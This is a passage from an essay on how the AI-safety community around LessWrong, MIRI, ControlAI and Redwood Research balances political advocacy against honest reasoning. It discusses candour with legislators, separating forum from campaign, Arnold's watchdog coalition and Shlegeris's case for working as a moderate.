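Another member asked why the community could not give up a little integrity while the world was at stake and recover it later. Habryka answered that a movement with billions of dollars and thousands of talented young people attracts outsiders who want to use them for other ends, and that members stop trusting each other when they see each other reasoning badly. He also mentioned a thought experiment in which someone pays Gandhi to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to murder. After the first pill, Gandhi objects less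 to taking a second. Similarly, a group that gives up some honesty may no longer care enough to recover it.

There is some evidence that influence attracts the wrong people. Raymond Arnold, another member of the LessWrong team, remembers that before FTX collapsed, people said anyone could get free money by claiming to care about the right causes. But this was a problem with money rather than politics, and it can affect a research funder too.

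The prediction remains untested, because LessWrong has never spent most of its time on advocacy. Its members were still publicly correcting their allies in 2026, for example by counting how few of ControlAI's supporters sat in the House of Commons. One commenter pointed out that Larsen and colleagues were mostly not proposing that people try to persuade others. They wanted tests for dangerous models, research papers and meetings with AI companies, and said they had little experience of government.

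Habryka wrote that many people in the community had overcome these problems, and that delaying AI was among the best things he could do himself. But the thought of 10,000 people all trying to do the same frightened him. His argument therefore supports leaving politics to a fairly small number of careful people rather than abstaining from it entirely.

### Separating the forum from the campaign

A group can protect its judgement by evaluating ideas in one place and campaigning in another, so that people can criticise a bill without feeling they are letting down a campaign. Arnold wants LessWrong to be a place for evaluation. He accepts posts arguing that a candidate would do good or harm, but objects to posts that use social pressure to change what members feel able to say. He was wary, for instance, of a public statement of support for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's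 book about extinction.

The separation is hard to maintain when the same people do both. LessWrong once redesigned its home page around that book. Neyman wrote in *Eric Neyman's Shortform* that he had mixed feelings about the redesign, because he thought that people should read the book but that the design looked like an endorsement of its message. A member who disagreed with the book could still have posted a criticism, but would have known where the site's owners stood.

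Separation can also leave campaigners without critics. In *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, an April 2025 discussion, LessWrong members considered a separate forum for AI policy, where professionals might feel more comfortable. One participant feared that policy specialists there would misunderstand the main technical problems and that nobody would correct them. LessWrong's discussions might stay accurate while the people who brief legislators made more mistakes, and those mistakes would do more harm.

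### Telling politicians the whole view

MIRI and ControlAI tell politicians plainly that superintelligence could cause extinction. Advocates who give the same opinion in public and in private do not have to keep track of what they told whom, and anyone who disagrees can challenge their real argument. MIRI says that many people at more cautious organisations privately agree with it but give a milder version in public. If so, a legislator who consults ten of them hears only mild opinions and wrongly concludes that few specialists are alarmed.

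ControlAI's Gabriel Alfour found that most politicians had never heard of the danger. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, he says most policy groups still act as if persuasion were the main difficulty, so they worry about respectability and the Overton window, the range of opinions people consider acceptable. If he is right, a milder message leaves out the danger that politicians haven't heard about.

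Candour has drawbacks even when politicians listen. Transformer suggested that the petrol-bomb attack on Sam Altman's house may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn public anger into political action. Sincere campaigners can also be overconfident, and politicians who know little about AI are unlikely to notice their mistakes.

In the April 2025 discussion, the commenter who thought LessWrong's norms ruled out effective political speech argued that politics requires omissions and some tolerance of bias. The commenter added that a group can hardly plan such a strategy on a public forum, where its targets can read it. The commenter's example of an omission was the old question of whose values a superintelligence should serve. Campaigners for a moratorium say little about it because almost everyone can agree to oppose a common danger,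 but a debate about values would divide people.

Another participant replied that deception often backfires and makes cooperation harder. The first commenter answered that nobody can tell the whole truth, so every speaker has to choose what to say based on what the listener is ready to hear.

That is true, since an advocate with ten minutes must leave out almost everything. But the commenter's example shows why some omissions are dangerous. According to the commenter, outsiders noticed that campaigners were avoiding the question and assumed they had sinister reasons. The commenter also suspected that people close to MIRI had come to consider the question less important because they had avoided it for so long, which is the kind of self-deception Habryka feared. Advocates could reasonably leave out details, but not anything that would probably change the listener's mind about the request.

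### A coalition that checks its candidates

In December 2025, Arnold's post *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* proposed a group of donors and voters who would support candidates together without simply trusting each other's recommendations. "Epistemics" here means how well people form their beliefs. Arnold had donated to Carrick Flynn because Flynn was an effective altruist, and felt uneasy about it. He was more confident about giving to Alex Bores, because of the RAISE Act.

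Arnold worried mainly about what he calls mutual reputation alliances, in which people recommend each other and keep quiet about each other's faults. The people who know whether a politician keeps promises often belong to such an alliance, and may fear retaliation if they speak. Others then make decisions without knowing what they have missed.

He proposes that the people who judge candidates be different from those who rally support. "Watchdogs" would investigate candidates and share their findings privately while a campaign was raising money quietly, then publish the findings so that readers could check the watchdogs' judgement. They would work as individuals, because colleagues in an organisation feel pressure to protect its reputation. They would also watch the coalition and warn its donors if it was becoming corrupt.

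Arnold would give the highest rating to a candidate who had upheld a principle even though it hurt them politically, had passed a useful law and had no record of ruthless or manipulative behaviour. A public promise would count for less, and private assurances for least. Ideally, someone with a record of spotting liars would vouch for any private assurances.

Bayes' rule shows why he prefers evidence that is hard to fake. Suppose that half of the candidates who ask for money would keep their promises on AI. If 90% of the reliable ones and 80% of the unreliable ones say they care about AI safety, hearing a candidate say so raises the chance that the candidate is reliable only from 50% to

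0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

If 30% of reliable candidates and 3% of unreliable ones have lost something by standing up for a principle, seeing that a candidate has done so raises the chance to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.03) ≈ 91%

But with these invented figures, 70% of reliable candidates would fail the stricter test, many of them because they had never held office. The coalition would make fewer mistakes like supporting a fraud, but it would also turn away good newcomers.

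One commenter doubted that breaking a public promise hurts politicians much. Another gave the counterexample of Britain's Liberal Democrats, who promised before the 2010 election to oppose higher university tuition fees, then joined a government that tripled the fees. The party fell from 57 seats to 8 at the next election. The second commenter acknowledged that voters may also have been angry about that government's spending cuts, so the broken promise may not have been the main cause.

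When another commenter asked who would check the watchdogs, Arnold replied that readers would. He also suggested prediction markets on whether candidates will keep particular promises, which would show over time whose judgement is good. That could take many years, because someone who guesses at random has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten yes-or-no questions right. Among 20 watchdogs who were only guessing, at least one would probably score that well. Watchdogs would also risk libel suits, which Arnold was not sure how to deal with.

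### Working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops safety techniques and encourages AI companies to use them. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (August 2025), he compared "moderates", who ask companies for changes that would burden them fairly little, with "radicals", who want restrictions that would burden them heavily, such as a pause. He argued that moderates have a large advantage because their audience is better informed.

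Shlegeris spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff, who know a lot about AI and notice when he bluffs. They find weak points in his arguments and often teach him something. He does not have to sound more certain than he is or defend allies he has little in common with. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know much less and whose attention is hard to get. He thought many radicals had become careless and repeated slogans, and he was surprised that LessWrong members had paid so little attention to this danger as they took up activism.

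He did not claim that this made moderates right about strategy, and said he was still undecided. He also thought working inside an AI company posed substantial risks to a person's judgement, which he tries to avoid by advising companies from outside.

Yudkowsky replied that people become accepted as moderates by believing things that sound reasonable. He cited an Open Philanthropy report that put the median date for human-level AI around 2050, a date he considered absurd even when the report appeared. Another commenter distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies, since someone can expect a catastrophe and still ask a company for a small change. Shlegeris was mostly defending the strategy, so Yudkowsky's objection only partly applies to his argument. But an adviser who wants to stay welcome at a company has a reason to make their beliefs sound moderate too.

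Other commenters replying to Shlegeris questioned the advantage itself. One pointed out that physicists have nearly all of the same benefits, so the benefits may come from working on easier questions. Working on easier questions doesn't help if the hard one is how to stop companies from building something dangerous. Another warned that people struggle to believe their friends are doing harm, which is one way regulators come to serve the industries they oversee. A third thought that large decisions inside companies, such as whether to replace the chief executive, depend more on alliances than on technical knowledge. If so, moderates lose much of their advantage when they ask for large changes.

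An expert audience can also be too demanding about details. One commenter described engineers who find an unproven step in an argument about extinction and then ignore the whole question, even though the conclusion doesn't depend on that step.

*What just happened?* makes the most serious charge, that alignment researchers who took a pragmatic approach helped the three leading AI companies advance their technology in the name of safety. If that is right, moderates could understand every technical detail and still make the danger worse.

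### A weak argument that persuades

Suppose an advocate wants a law requiring independent audits of the most powerful AI models. The strong argument is that developers cannot be sure a model that behaves well in tests will behave well after release. Legislators hear this argument and do nothing. They do respond to a true story about a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous advice, but the audits look for catastrophic risks and would not have prevented that advice.

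An advocate who believes politics requires omissions would tell the story and let the legislators draw the wrong conclusion. This may win the vote, but legislators who think they are protecting teenagers may rewrite the audits to cover chatbot conversations and drop the tests for catastrophic risks. Arnold warns that an alliance can fail in this way, by achieving something that only resembles its goal.

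A candid advocate would say that the audits would not have helped the teenager, and would keep explaining the strong argument. Alfour's experience suggests checking whether legislators have rejected that argument or have never had it explained to them. If they have rejected it, the advocate may lose the vote by being candid.

Keeping the forum separate from the campaign would let other people write openly that the story is irrelevant, but it would not determine what the advocate says. An opponent could still read one of their posts aloud at a hearing, and if fear of that kept them silent, the separation would have failed.

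In Arnold's coalition, someone who rallies support might use the story, but a watchdog should report that it is misleading. Donors would then have to decide whether to keep funding a tactic that works. But his watchdogs mostly examine candidates and the coalition as a whole, so they might never hear about one private briefing.

A moderate could use the strong argument to persuade company engineers who understand it to accept audits voluntarily. The moderate would not need the story, but could not compel a company that refused.

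The advocate could also use the legislators' concern more honestly, by supporting a separate rule about chatbots and young people in exchange for votes for audits. Everyone would then know what each measure does. This bargain takes longer to arrange, and legislators may accept the rule and still vote against the audits.

### What people have tried and measured

People have tried parts of all these proposals. LessWrong keeps most political appeals off its front page, MIRI and ControlAI speak candidly, and some AI companies have begun researching the safeguards that Shlegeris recommends. Arnold's proposed coalition is the least developed. Organisers had already raised a lot of money for candidates by quietly contacting thousands of people and coordinating hundreds of donors. He wanted these networks to add the checks he described.

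Supporters of these proposals count briefings, signatures, donations or adopted safeguards, but those figures don't measure whether the people involved judge evidence better or worse than before. Shlegeris has a low opinion of radicals and his critics have a low opinion of moderates, but these are impressions from people who have already chosen a strategy.

Forecasts would provide a better test. Researchers could ask advocates and technical researchers the same questions, such as whether a bill will pass or a model will reach a certain score, and grade the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where lower is better. Someone who gives a 90% chance to a bill that fails scores 0.9² = 0.81, while someone who gives it 60% scores 0.36. The study would need forecasts from before people became advocates, because those who choose advocacy may already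 differ from those who do not. With perhaps 100 such advocates worldwide, it might detect the rapid collapse that Habryka predicted, but could easily miss a slow decline.
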